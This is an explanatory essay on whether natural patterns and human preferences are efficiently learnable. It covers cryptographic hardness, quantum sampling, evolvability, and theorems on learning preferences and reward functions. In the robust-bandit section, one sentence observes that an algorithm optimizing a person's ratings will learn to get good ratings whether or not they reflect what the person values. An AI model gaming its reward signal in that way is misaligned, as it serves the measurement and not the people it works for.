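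- A known fast procedure picks a polynomial-size circuit at random. The learner, which may query the circuit on inputs of its choice, can predict its output on uniformly random inputs slightly better than by guessing.

These are average-case guarantees. In the second and third items, for example, some fast process must have chosen the secret data, and the learner may fail on a small fraction of choices. Because all four items are equivalent, a general method for the last would imply methods for the rest, even though the last looks much easier.

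Universal extrapolation treats the data as the output of a random program:

1. Give a universal computer random bits as its program and run it for $t$ steps. This defines a probability for every possible output, and outputs with short, fast programs get relatively high probabilities.
2. Given the data so far, choose at random among the programs whose output begins with that data, and use whatever the chosen program prints next as the prediction.
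3. If the true process has a description of $d$ bits, a random program begins with that description with probability about $2^{-d}$. The universal distribution therefore gives each possible dataset at least about $2^{-d}$ times its true probability.

The third step limits the total error. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a model $\mu$ from a true distribution $D$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|\mu) = \sum_x D(x)\log_2\frac{D(x)}{\mu(x)},$$

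which is the average number of extra bits needed to store samples from $D$ with a code designed for $\mu$. Over a sequence of $m$ outputs, the divergences add up to at most about $d$ bits, so the average per output is about $d/m$ and shrinks as the data grow.

The difficult step is choosing a random program that fits the data, because this means working backward from an output to the bits that produced it. If one-way functions do not exist, a fast algorithm can do this for typical data.

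The learner needs a modest amount of data, on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations for a process with an $s$-bit initial state, error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. With a 128-bit state and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 10%, that is 128,000 observations, up to a constant factor. An earlier algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum needed on the order of $s/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$, or 128 million in the same case, and it also had to know the process in advance.

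The learner predicts a label by extrapolating many times and giving the majority answer, because a single extrapolation only imitates the source. Suppose a label is 1 two-thirds of the time. A single extrapolation also gives 1 two-thirds of the time, so it is right with probability $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2 = 5/9$, while always answering 1 is right with probability 2/3.

For one particular secret, the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with what Hirahara and Nanashima call the secret's computational depth. This is roughly the difference in length between the shortest program that prints the secret within a time limit and the shortest that prints it with no limit. A typical random string isn't deep, because no program does much better than listing it. A string of zeros isn't deep either, because a short program prints it quickly. Deep strings have short descriptions that take a very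 long time to turn into the full string. Fast processes almost never produce deep strings, but slow ones might. A genome is the result of billions of years of selection, so it might be deep. If it is, the algorithm could be slow to model it even in a world without one-way functions.

Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" because weather forecasts and recommendation systems there could be extremely good. P and NP differ in this world, so Hassabis's suspicion that P ≠ NP is compatible with the literal conjecture. The literal conjecture is incompatible with secure cryptography, because for patterns generated by fast classical processes, an average-case version of it is essentially equivalent to the claim that one-way functions don't exist.

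### Modeling complexity as chance

A defender of the conjecture could reply that a model of encrypted traffic doesn't have to decrypt it and can describe it as random instead. Fortnow (2026) proves in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that this is the best a fast model can do for a pseudorandom source.

Fortnow represents a trained model as a probability distribution over strings. A language model gives a probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string, so a polynomial-size circuit with the model's weights built in can compute it. The model gives every string at least an exponentially small probability, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never outputs zero. The source of the strings is a pseudorandom generator that gets a fresh random seed each time. Sampling from it is easy, but computing the probability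 of a given string is hard.

The theorem is that any such model must be almost uniform if it fits the source at least as well as the uniform distribution does.

Take a generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 1,000 bits. At most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings can ever appear, or about one in $10^{262}$. If different seeds give different outputs, each of those strings has probability $2^{-128}$, while the uniform distribution $U$ gives it $2^{-1000}$. The divergence is

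$$\mathrm{KL}(D\|U) = \log_2\frac{2^{-128}}{2^{-1000}} = 872 \text{ bits}.$$

With unlimited computing power, we could store each of the generator's 1,000-bit outputs in 128 bits by finding and storing its seed, while a code based on the uniform distribution needs all 1,000 bits. Yet if the generator is secure, no fast test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips.

The proof compares two averages. For a model $\mu$, let the excess of a string $x$ be $\log_2(1/\mu(x)) - 1000$, the length in bits of the model's code for $x$, minus 1,000.

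- Over truly random strings, the average excess is $\mathrm{KL}(U\|\mu)$, which is never negative.
- Over the generator's outputs, the average excess is $\mathrm{KL}(D\|\mu) - 872$, which is zero or less if the model fits at least as well as the uniform distribution.

A fast algorithm can compute the excess of any string, so a noticeable gap between the two averages would give a fast test to tell the generator from coin flips. Since no such test exists, both averages must be close to zero. The model is therefore almost uniform, and its divergence from the source is still almost exactly 872 bits. The theorem is asymptotic, so the example assumes that 1,000 bits is long enough for it to hold.

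The situation changes if the source keeps the same key, as in Fortnow's example of random inputs $x$ paired with their encryptions under a cipher like AES. A very good fast model then exists, with the key stored in its weights, but a learner that could find this model from samples would break the cipher. The theorem describes the best model but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Does describing a source as random count as modeling its pattern? Fortnow thinks such descriptions explain much of machine learning's strength, because a model that assigns probabilities to several outcomes can handle systems too complex to predict exactly. Google's video generator Veo, one of Hassabis's favorite examples, may work this way. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Veo had learned to depict liquids surprisingly well from videos alone, and he took this as a sign of simpler underlying structure.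 But a convincing video only has to show a plausible splash, which may not be the splash the real liquid would make.

For simulation and probabilistic forecasts, plausible outcomes with the right frequencies may be enough. According to the 2024 conjecture, however, a learner will discover the pattern as well as model it. Someone who knows the seed can predict all 1,000 bits, while a uniform model gets about half of them right. If calling the output random counts as success, pseudorandom generators don't refute the conjecture, but it can no longer claim that the learner discovers what generates the output.

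### Quantum systems that nobody designed

If one-way functions exist, computers can produce unlearnable patterns, so the laws of physics allow them. On the physical reading, the question is whether such patterns also arise without a designer.

Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple local rules, would be "right on the boundary", but he expected that a classical computer could model most of them by running them forward. Running one forward requires knowing its rule and starting state. Some cellular automata can carry out any computation, so they can run a pseudorandom function with its key hidden in the starting state. Simple local rules therefore don't guarantee that a system can be learned, although in this example someone has to choose the starting state.

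Quantum mechanics is a stronger candidate, because classical computers appear unable to simulate quantum systems efficiently in general. Hirahara and Nanashima's positive results assume that a fast classical program could generate the data, so they don't cover quantum processes that no such program can imitate. The December 2025 Quantum Frontiers essay *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* discusses whether such processes refute the claim that classical AI can learn every natural pattern.

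The essay argues that quantum sampling, the obvious candidate for a natural pattern that cannot be learned, is not an example of one. A quantum computer runs a random circuit, and measuring its qubits gives a random string of bits. Google did this in 2019, and in 2024 a newer Google chip took minutes for a task that would take the best classical computers $10^{25}$ years. Running the circuit many times gives a list of strings, and a second list from the same circuit looks unrelated to the first. If no experiment can confirm or refute a prediction about the strings, they contain no pattern to learn.

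This is a little too strong, because some strings are more likely than others. Kalai (2020), in *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature*, explains how Google's test uses this fact. For $n$ qubits, the test multiplies the ideal probability of each observed string by $2^n$, averages the results and subtracts 1. The expected score is 0 for uniformly random strings and 1 for a perfect device. Google claimed a score above 0.001 for its 53-qubit circuit, but computing the ideal probabilities for this circuit was infeasible, so Google had to extrapolate from smaller and simpler ones. The samples contain a statistical pattern, but the known way of checking it becomes infeasible at the point where the sampling task becomes hard.

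Unsolved problems in chemistry aren't necessarily better counterexamples. Nobody understands the electronic structure of FeMoco, the molecule that lets certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form. But a single molecule, like any single fixed function, isn't a hard problem in the formal sense, because solving it takes a fixed amount of computation, however large. Quantum Frontiers adds that when a system has a fixed number of adjustable parameters, its physical properties usually vary smoothly with them. A learner that has seen enough cases can then predict the ones in between, even if calculating each case from scratch is very hard. A quantum computer might be needed to produce the training data, but not to make predictions afterward.

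For a signal that might defeat classical learners, the essay considers a family of quantum systems of every size $N$, where the number of independent parameters grows polynomially with $N$. It requires three conditions:

- A quantum algorithm can compute the signal efficiently. This excludes signals so faint that they shrink exponentially with $N$.
- An ideal quantum computer can verify the signal. The average value of a repeated measurement would qualify.
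- For randomly chosen parameters, the signal is typically hard to compute classically.

The second condition rules out sampling, and the third rules out problems whose hard cases don't arise in practice. Even so, the essay concludes only that a classical learner *might* fail. Training data can contain answers that a classical computer couldn't have computed, so a problem that is hard without data may become easy with it. To rule out all fast learners, the signal would have to stay hard even for algorithms with a polynomial amount of helpful data built in.

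The essay gives one demonstrated example of a classically complex signal: out-of-time-order correlators, which Google measured in random quantum circuits. These correlators describe how a small disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The circuits ran on an engineered device, and the essay leaves the search for real-world examples to future research, so the physical reading remains open. Verification also matters for practical purposes. If a computer designs a superconductor, making the material and finding that it works verifies the prediction. Patterns that nobody could ever verify, even with a quantum computer, would be useless, so a defender of the conjecture could give them up and lose little.

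In the interview with Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis gave a more radical answer. He questioned whether current quantum theory is complete and suggested that there may be a simpler underlying description that classical systems can model more easily. Finding one would be a discovery about physics, and nothing in learning theory implies that it exists.

### What evolution can find

Fridman summarized the narrow reading as the claim that anything able to evolve can be efficiently modeled, and Hassabis agreed that there was some truth in it. Hassabis also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that neural networks are very good at following gradients, so they can handle an enormous space of possibilities if it has a slope to follow. Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) describes precisely when evolution has such a slope.

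In Valiant's model, an organism faces conditions $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$, such as which of its proteins are active. An ideal function $f$ gives the best response to each condition, either $+1$ or $-1$. The organism's actual response is $r(x)$, and its performance is

$$\mathrm{Perf}_f(r,D) = \sum_x f(x)\,r(x)\,D(x).$$

Performance is 1 if the organism always responds ideally and $-1$ if it never does. In each generation, mutation produces a polynomial number of variants, and selection among them depends on their performance over a polynomial number of experiences. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process gets within $\varepsilon$ of perfect performance in a polynomial number of generations.

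Suppose all conditions are equally likely and the ideal response is $+1$ exactly when proteins 1 and 4 are both active. An organism that instead responds to proteins 2 and 3 has performance 1/4. A mutation that replaces protein 2 with protein 1 raises this to 1/2, and then replacing protein 3 with protein 4 raises it to 1. Each improvement is large enough for selection to act on. Valiant proved that rules of this type, monotone conjunctions, are evolvable when all conditions are equally likely. With $n$ proteins there are only about $n^2$ possible mutations at each step, so they can all occur in a moderately sized population.

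Now suppose the ideal response depends on whether the number of active proteins among 1 and 4 is odd. A parity rule based on proteins 2 and 3 has performance 0, and so does one based on proteins 1 and 3, even though it includes one of the right proteins. Every parity rule based on a wrong subset has performance 0, so selection cannot favor a partly correct subset over a completely wrong one. Valiant showed that evolving arbitrary parity functions would take exponentially many generations or an exponentially large population.

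This is because selection responds only to overall performance, which is an average over many experiences. A statistical query learner can obtain the same averages, so it can simulate any evolutionary process in the model, and the lower bound for parity therefore applies to evolution too. *Evolvability* in this sense is strictly narrower than efficient learnability, since Gaussian elimination learns parity efficiently from correct labels. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* describes Vitaly Feldman's later result that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it using only the performance of its candidate rules.

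This supports the narrow reading. If a mechanism evolved toward a target in an evolvable class, a fast algorithm can learn that target from examples. Each example must pair the conditions the mechanism responds to with the right response, and the conditions must follow the same distribution as when the mechanism evolved. Because the evolved mechanism is close to ideal, it can supply these responses almost perfectly.

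But Valiant's theorems cover only a single stage of evolution with one fixed target. He suggests that evolution as a whole consists of many such stages, where the environment and the results of earlier stages make each new target reachable. An observer sees the finished organism but not the intermediate targets. A pseudorandom function is also built from simple parts. A few examples are enough to learn what one logic gate does, but no fast learner can work out the whole circuit's behavior from its inputs and final outputs. Valiant's model doesn't rule out a sequence of stages that builds such a circuit. However, every stage would have to be useful to the organism, and this gap in the proof isn't evidence that evolution has built one.

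An evolved system can produce patterns that are hard to learn. Evolution produced human brains, and a person with pencil and paper can compute a cipher. Hassabis's exception for man-made things covers the cipher but not the brain that computes it. A learner that models people has to model what their brains produce, and a later section considers whether ordinary human behavior contains anything as hard to learn as a cipher.

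### Noise and stability

Kalai (2016), in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)*, offers a different reason for thinking that natural processes are learnable. Even very simple circuits can be hard to learn from examples, so he asks why people can learn the laws of physics from experiments at all. He answers that noise leaves natural systems with a simple mathematical form.

We can write any function of $n$ bits as a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each subset of the bits. A parity's degree is the size of its subset. If noise flips each bit independently with probability $t$, the weight of a degree-$k$ parity is multiplied by $(1-2t)^k$. With 5% noise, a parity on two bits keeps 81% of its weight, but a parity on 50 bits keeps only about 0.5%. The noisy function is therefore close to a low-degree polynomial.

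A learner can estimate each remaining weight by averaging over the data. For 100 bits, there are 166,751 parities of degree 3 or less, which is manageable. But Kalai puts the relevant degree at roughly $1/t$, or 20 for 5% noise, and there are about $7 \times 10^{20}$ parities of degree 20 or less. The method takes polynomial time for any fixed noise level, but it is practical only if the noise is heavy or the system is simpler than the noise alone would make it.

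Kalai's argument depends on a controversial view of physics. He holds that noise in quantum devices can't be reduced far enough for them to outperform classical computers, or for error correction to make qubits substantially more stable. He wrote in 2016 that a definite demonstration of either would refute this view. Kalai acknowledged that Google's 2019 experiment seemed to refute his argument and that many experts disagreed with him, but he argued that the evidence was too weak. Google's later results, as Quantum Frontiers describes them, make his position harder to defend.

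A weaker version of Kalai's argument might apply to matter on a small scale, but not to everything that can be built from it. Most matter has no error correction, so noise could keep its behavior simple even if engineers can suppress noise in a quantum computer. But Kalai's account also explains how noisy parts can make a reliable classical bit. The bit takes the majority value of many parts, and the majority function has a good low-degree approximation. Reliable bits make classical computers possible, and classical computers can run ciphers. Living cells also store and process information reliably, so noise alone doesn't show that they are easy to learn.

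The stability of natural systems has a similar weakness as evidence that their patterns can be learned. Kalai points out that finding a system's lowest-energy state is NP-hard in general, even for classical systems, and that there are good theoretical reasons to think that settling into any stable state can be intractable too. Yet natural systems settle all the time, so the ones around us must be unusually easy cases. This fits Hassabis's explanation of why proteins fold quickly. But it shows only that a fast process leads to the stable state, and a fast process can still be unlearnable. Long-lasting patterns can also be unpredictable, as with an encrypted message carved in granite.

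Fridman suggested defining a complexity class of "learnable natural systems", and Hassabis replied that he was working with colleagues on an idea like this. Such a class would help only if its definition of "natural" didn't already assume learnability. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, use a definition that avoids this, though it concerns what is natural in mathematics, not what arises in the physical world. Roughly, they treat a statement about a function class as natural if its truth doesn't change when every computer involved gets access to the same extra source of answers. They prove that if a natural class is learnable from finitely many examples and a program can list its functions, then some algorithm learns it. The theorem doesn't limit how long the algorithm takes, so it doesn't establish the "efficiently" in Hassabis's conjecture.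 Proving the narrow reading would require a definition of "evolved" or "stable" that we can check without first learning the system, and a proof that any system meeting the definition can be learned quickly.

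## Learning preferences from choices and comparisons

Learning theory can treat a person's preferences as an unknown function from a set of options to a choice. How hard the preferences are to learn depends mostly on the function class, the form the learner assumes they take. If every feature of an option adds a fixed amount to its value, a fast algorithm can learn someone's preferences from a few thousand choices. But if the value of one item can depend on everything that comes with it, the learner may need more than polynomially many examples, even with unlimited computing power.

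### Preferences that are weighted sums

Economists who study "revealed preference" infer what people like from what they buy. Traditionally, they ask whether any utility function, which assigns a number to each bundle of goods, can explain a record of past purchases. Predicting future purchases is harder. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, which first appeared in 2012, cite a result by Beigman and Vohra. If utility may be any function that increases with the amount of each good, no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions under every distribution of prices and budgets, however many past purchases it is given.

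The learner therefore has to assume more, and the simplest assumption is that utility is linear. A bundle contains between 0 and 1 units of each of $d$ goods. If $x_j$ is the amount of good $j$ and $a_j$ is the value of a full unit, the bundle's utility is $\sum_j a_j x_j$. If a unit of good $j$ costs $p_j$, a buyer with a fixed budget does best by buying goods in decreasing order of value per dollar, $a_j/p_j$, until the money runs out.

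Each purchase then puts a bound on the ratio between two values. Suppose someone buys tea at \$4 a box and leaves coffee at \$2. Tea must be worth at least twice as much to them as coffee. On another day tea costs \$6, coffee still costs \$2, and they buy coffee, so tea is worth at most three times as much. The learner can now predict the choice whenever tea costs less than twice or more than three times as much as coffee. It can't predict the choice at price ratios in between. If such ratios are common, the next few purchases will narrow the range, and if they are rare, the learner will seldom face a choice it can't predict.

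Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps bounds like these for every pair of goods. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, found a more economical method that fits all the values at once. It looks for weights under which every bundle the buyer chose beats every alternative by a clear margin. There can be exponentially many alternatives, but it is enough to check the second-best one, which the algorithm finds in time proportional to $d$. The number of purchases it needs is

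$$O\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

and no algorithm can manage with fewer than about $(d-1+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, up to a constant.

With 50 goods and the error and failure probability both set to 5%, the upper bound is $(50 \times 3.0 + 3.0)/0.05$, or about 3,000 purchases, again up to a constant. The lower bound is about 1,000. The same calculation for Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm gives about 540,000.

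The upper bound applies beyond shopping, to anyone who always picks the option with the highest weighted sum of 50 features, such as the rent, size and location of an apartment. The algorithm stays fast as long as there is a quick way to find the second-best option, which is trivial when the person is comparing only two.

### Preferences over bundles

A weighted sum can't express that a second umbrella is worth less than the first. To allow for this, let a valuation $f$ assign a value to every subset of $n$ items. The valuation is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. For all bundles $S \subseteq T$ and every item $i$ outside $T$,

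$$f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \le f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S).$$

A broader class, known as XOS, contains valuations that are the best of several additive ones:

$$f(S) = \max_j \sum_{i \in S} w_{ji}.$$

A traveler can visit either a city, where museums are worth 5 and restaurants 4, or a ski resort, where skiing is worth 7 and restaurants 1, but not both. A voucher for skiing is worth 7, and adding a restaurant voucher raises this to 8. Vouchers for skiing and museums together are also worth 7, but adding the restaurant voucher raises this to 9, because the traveler now prefers the city. The restaurant voucher adds more to the larger bundle, so this XOS valuation is not submodular.

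Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, asked how well an algorithm can learn such valuations if it gets the exact value of each example bundle, which is more than a purchase would reveal. Instead of exact predictions, they asked for an estimate $f$ of the true valuation $f^*$ that satisfies

$$f(S) \le f^*(S) \le \alpha f(S)$$

on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of bundles. If $\alpha$ is 10, an estimate of 3 means that the true value is somewhere between 3 and 30.

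For submodular valuations, Balcan and Harvey's algorithm achieves $\alpha = \sqrt{n+1}$. They also proved that no algorithm with polynomially many examples can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}/\log n$. The bounds nearly match for XOS valuations, where *Learning Valuation Functions* (Balcan, Constantin and colleagues, 2011) gives an upper bound of about $\sqrt{n}$ and a lower bound of about $\sqrt{n}/\log n$.

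For 50 items and the same 5% tolerances, Balcan and Harvey's guarantee requires about 580,000 examples and still allows estimates that are too low by a factor of 7. The lower bounds are almost uninformative at this size, since $\sqrt{50}/\log 50$ is less than 2. For a million items, they are roughly 7 for submodular valuations and 72 for XOS valuations, up to constants.

The short proof of the XOS lower bound uses a collection of random sets whose number grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. Each set contains about $\sqrt{n}$ items, and any two share at most about $\log n$. A coin flip for each set decides whether the person likes it. The value of a bundle is the largest number of items it shares with any liked set. This is an XOS valuation in which each liked set is one alternative and each item in it is worth 1. A liked set is worth about $\sqrt{n}$ and a disliked one at most about $\log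 n$, but the coin flip for one set gives no information about any other. Polynomially many examples cover only a tiny share of the sets, so the learner has to guess which of the rest the person likes.

These lower bounds are limits on data, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. In the submodular case, Balcan and Harvey proved that letting the learner choose bundles and ask for their values doesn't help either.

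A real person is unlikely to have a valuation like this, because a person's tastes have to fit in a brain and such a long list of coin flips has no short description. If a valuation takes $s$ bits to describe, there are at most $2^s$ candidates, and by the finite-class bound, a number of examples proportional to $s$ is enough. The limit on data then disappears for any reasonable $s$, but computation can still be a limit. Balcan and Harvey showed that if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm achieves a factor of $n^{1/3-c}$ for any fixed $c > 0$, even for submodular valuations that a fast program can compute on every bundle the learner will meet.

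Limiting an XOS valuation to $R$ alternatives also makes it easier to learn. Balcan and colleagues (2011) used the fact that the $L$-th power of the largest of $R$ numbers lies between the average of their $L$-th powers and $R$ times that average. The average is a polynomial of degree $L$, which a learner can fit as a weighted sum of products of up to $L$ items. This reduces the approximation factor to about $R^{1/L}$. With 16 destinations, 50 items and $L = 4$, the factor is about 2 and the learner has to fit about 250,000 weights. Balcan and colleagues also found that many of their algorithms still work if the learner observes only whether the person buys a bundle at a quoted price, not the bundle's value.

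Easier data can also make valuations easier to learn, though the result is sometimes not useful. If each example bundle includes each item independently at random, then a submodular valuation in which no item adds more than 1 gives nearly all bundles about the same value, provided that the average is large. An algorithm can then approximate the valuation within a constant factor by always predicting a fixed fraction of the average. This satisfies the definition of learning, but because the prediction is the same for every bundle, it doesn't show which one the person would choose.

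### When the assumed form is wrong

So far the person's preferences have fitted the assumed form exactly. Real people make mistakes, and their preferences are unlikely to be exact weighted sums, so agnostic learning is the more realistic standard. Balcan and colleagues (2014) showed that if a buyer follows a linear utility on all but a fraction $\eta$ of occasions, a learner with enough data and computing power can predict purchases with an error of at most $\eta + \varepsilon$. This result covers only how much data is needed, and their fast algorithm relies on there being no exceptions.

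The lack of a fast algorithm may be a real obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that for many natural classes, realizable learning is easy and agnostic learning is computationally intractable. They cite, among other works, Amit Daniely's 2016 paper on halfspaces. Linear preferences produce halfspaces, because someone who compares two options by a weighted sum of their features prefers the first whenever the weighted difference is positive. In the worst case, then, a person who occasionally departs from a weighted sum can be far harder to model than one who never does, because agnostic learning allows the exceptions to fall wherever they mislead the learner most.

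Strict requirements have the same problem. A tenant who accepts an apartment only if it is affordable, is close to work and allows pets applies a conjunction. The fastest known algorithm for agnostically learning conjunctions takes far more than polynomial time.

A larger class doesn't always solve this. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a learner's class can contain the truth only if the learner is more expressive than its environment. People may be as complex as the system that models them, and they may also be modeling it. If two players each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class, the best response to that class can fall outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

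Kosoy and Pathak study an alternative to agnostic learning called robust bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions, or "arms", in which the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it picks. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis describes the world only partly. It gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and an adversary may use any of them in any round. An arm's value is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. If $V^*$ is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

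$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right],$$

where $r(x_t,y_t)$ is the reward for arm $x_t$ and outcome $y_t$.

For example, an assistant might suggest meals and get one rating for taste and another for healthiness. A hypothesis might specify the average total of the two ratings for each meal, but not how the total splits between them. The assistant then doesn't need a correct theory of why the split changes from day to day.

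In Kosoy and Pathak's linear version, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. A polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that growth rate. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that records which combinations of arm and outcome it has seen. It picks arms optimistically, with a bonus for outcomes far from anything in the record, and stays with one arm until the average outcome clearly doesn't fit. Then it enlarges the ellipsoid. This can happen only about $\log T$ times, so outcomes that don't fit rarely add to the regret. Kosoy and Pathak's original bound was $T^{2/3}$, and GPT-6 Astra improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, that lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, before the other factors.

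Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the ways to divide a fixed total among several categories) instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. These are worst-case results, so typical instances may be easier.

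The positive result has limits as a model of learning preferences. The learner competes only with the worst-case value of the best arm, which may be low. The result also assumes that the mapping from outcomes to reward is known in advance. If the outcome is a person's rating, the algorithm will learn to get good ratings, whether or not they reflect what the person values.

### Which reward functions are learnable

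For AI systems, the unknown function is often a reward function, which marks each response to a prompt as good or bad. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) determined which classes of reward functions a system can learn to satisfy in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In their setup, an existing model generates $k$ responses to each prompt, and each response has at least some fixed probability $\gamma$ of being good. During training, the learner sees which responses in each batch are good. It must then pick a good response from a new batch for a new prompt.

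In this setting, a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if what Hanneke and colleagues call its alignment dimension is finite. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is chosen as the winner. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest set of comparisons such that, for every choice of winners, some reward function in the class accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

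A class can have an infinite VC dimension and still pass this test. Suppose every prompt has a safe response, which is always good, and a risky response, which may be good or bad independently for each prompt. Nobody can learn the full reward function from finitely many examples. But the alignment dimension is 0, and a learner can choose well with no training. It picks the safe response if the batch contains one and otherwise picks the risky response, which must be good if anything in the batch is.

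Hanneke and colleagues also show that the common approach of learning a reward function and then picking the response it favors can fail. Suppose the responses to each prompt run from cautious to bold, and every response up to some unknown point is good. Picking the most cautious response in the batch always works. A learner that first labels every response good or bad will often put the boundary in the wrong place, so it can't separate a good response from a slightly bolder bad one. Reward models in practice give graded scores, and a score that fell steadily with boldness would solve this example. It is still unknown whether graded scores are enough in general.

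Their own method learns to compare two responses, then compares every pair among the $k$ responses in a batch. If the comparisons are correct and the batch contains $B$ bad responses, every good response wins at least $B$ times and every bad one at most $B-1$ times, so the response with the most wins is good. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs about $k^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ training batches when the alignment dimension is $d$.

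This theorem concerns data and sets no limit on running time. If a pseudorandom function with a 512-bit key determines which responses are good, the alignment dimension is at most 512, so the class is learnable. Yet no fast learner would choose good responses noticeably more often than chance. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class and that someone has marked every response in the batch as good or bad. Human annotators more often say only which of two responses they prefer, which reveals less because both may be good or both bad.

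### Asking questions and seeing the reasoning

A learner that can ask questions can choose informative ones. If it knows that someone values tea between two and three times as much as coffee, it can offer tea at 2.5 times the price of coffee and halve the range with one answer. Balcan and colleagues (2014) showed that about $bd$ such offers, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to find a linear utility over $d$ goods exactly if each value has $b$ bits. For 50 goods and ten-bit values, that is around 500 offers, compared with 3,000 random purchases for 95% accuracy. A single purchase can be enough to learn the preferences of someone who wants goods only in a fixed proportion, such as flour and eggs.

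Asking questions does not remove the lower bound for submodular valuations, however, and the questions have to make sense to the person answering. Balcan and Harvey mention that hired annotators have trouble labeling artificial examples, which are often the most useful ones for an algorithm to ask about.

Seeing how a person reached a decision can help more than seeing the decision alone. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study a rule that reads a string of symbols and adds one more. Repeating the rule $T$ times produces a chain of thought, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner sees either the answers alone or the whole chains.

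If the class of rules has VC dimension $d$ and the chain has $T$ steps, learning from answers alone can take a number of examples proportional to $Td$. When the learner also sees the chain, a number proportional to $d \log T$ is enough. For 100 steps, this reduces the factor multiplying $d$ from 100 to about 5.

The gain in computing time can be much greater. Suppose the rule is a halfspace applied to the most recent symbols. If the learner sees the chain, each step is a separate example of the same rule, and linear programming quickly finds weights that fit. Joshi and colleagues proved that learning from answers alone is intractable under cryptographic assumptions. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends this gap to online learning, in which the learner makes predictions one at a time and gets feedback after each.

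For human preferences, this suggests collecting people's reasons along with their choices. But the theorems assume that the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer. When people explain a choice afterward, they may give reasons that had little to do with it, and the theorems don't cover that case.

Combining reasons from several people creates another difficulty, even if all of them are honest and correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sources, which can be pictured as two loan officers who would reach the same verdict on every application but reason differently. One officer handles all the applications that end in rejection, and the other handles all the approvals. Each officer's notes on their own cases contain no information beyond the verdict. Their notes on the other officer's cases would be informative,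 but the learner never sees those. Under assumptions about lattices or pseudorandom generators, no fast algorithm can then predict verdicts noticeably better than guessing, even though every note is correct and labeled with its author's name.

A learner in this position can still train one model on each officer's notes and run both on a new case. One of the two models will almost always reproduce the reasoning of the officer who would have handled that case, but the learner can't tell which one.

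The same paper shows that mixing unlabeled reasoning from a slowly growing number of sources can also make learning intractable, even when every source covers all kinds of cases. Learning becomes efficient again if only the examples from one source are kept, but no fast algorithm can pick out those examples in general.

Asking for reasoning in rounds avoids both problems. In each round, the learner picks a small set of cases and gets the reasoning for all of them from one source, though the next round may use a different source. Boosting then combines the rules learned in each round. The learner still needs more final answers to reach higher accuracy, but the amount of reasoning it needs from each source stays the same. A developer could follow this design by giving each annotator a complete batch of varied cases instead of assigning cases by type.

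Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that hardness results covering every possible input distribution don't reflect how difficult learning is in practice. Their setup also assumes that all the sources agree on every answer. People with different values disagree on some answers, so there may be no single target for the learner to find.

### What a reward model's accuracy shows about hardness

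Developers usually learn preferences by training a reward model, a network that scores responses so that its scores match human comparisons. They can test it on comparisons not used in training by counting how often the response that people preferred gets the higher score. High accuracy is direct evidence that an existing algorithm can learn these preferences, to that accuracy and on that kind of data. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern worst cases that may not include the preferences tested.

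Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because people's judgments are noisy. The standard statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that if two responses have true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, people prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

When the rewards of two options differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward option is 73%. A reward model with the true rewards would still be wrong about 27% of such comparisons. Asking people the same question several times gives an estimate of the highest achievable accuracy, and only accuracy below that needs another explanation.

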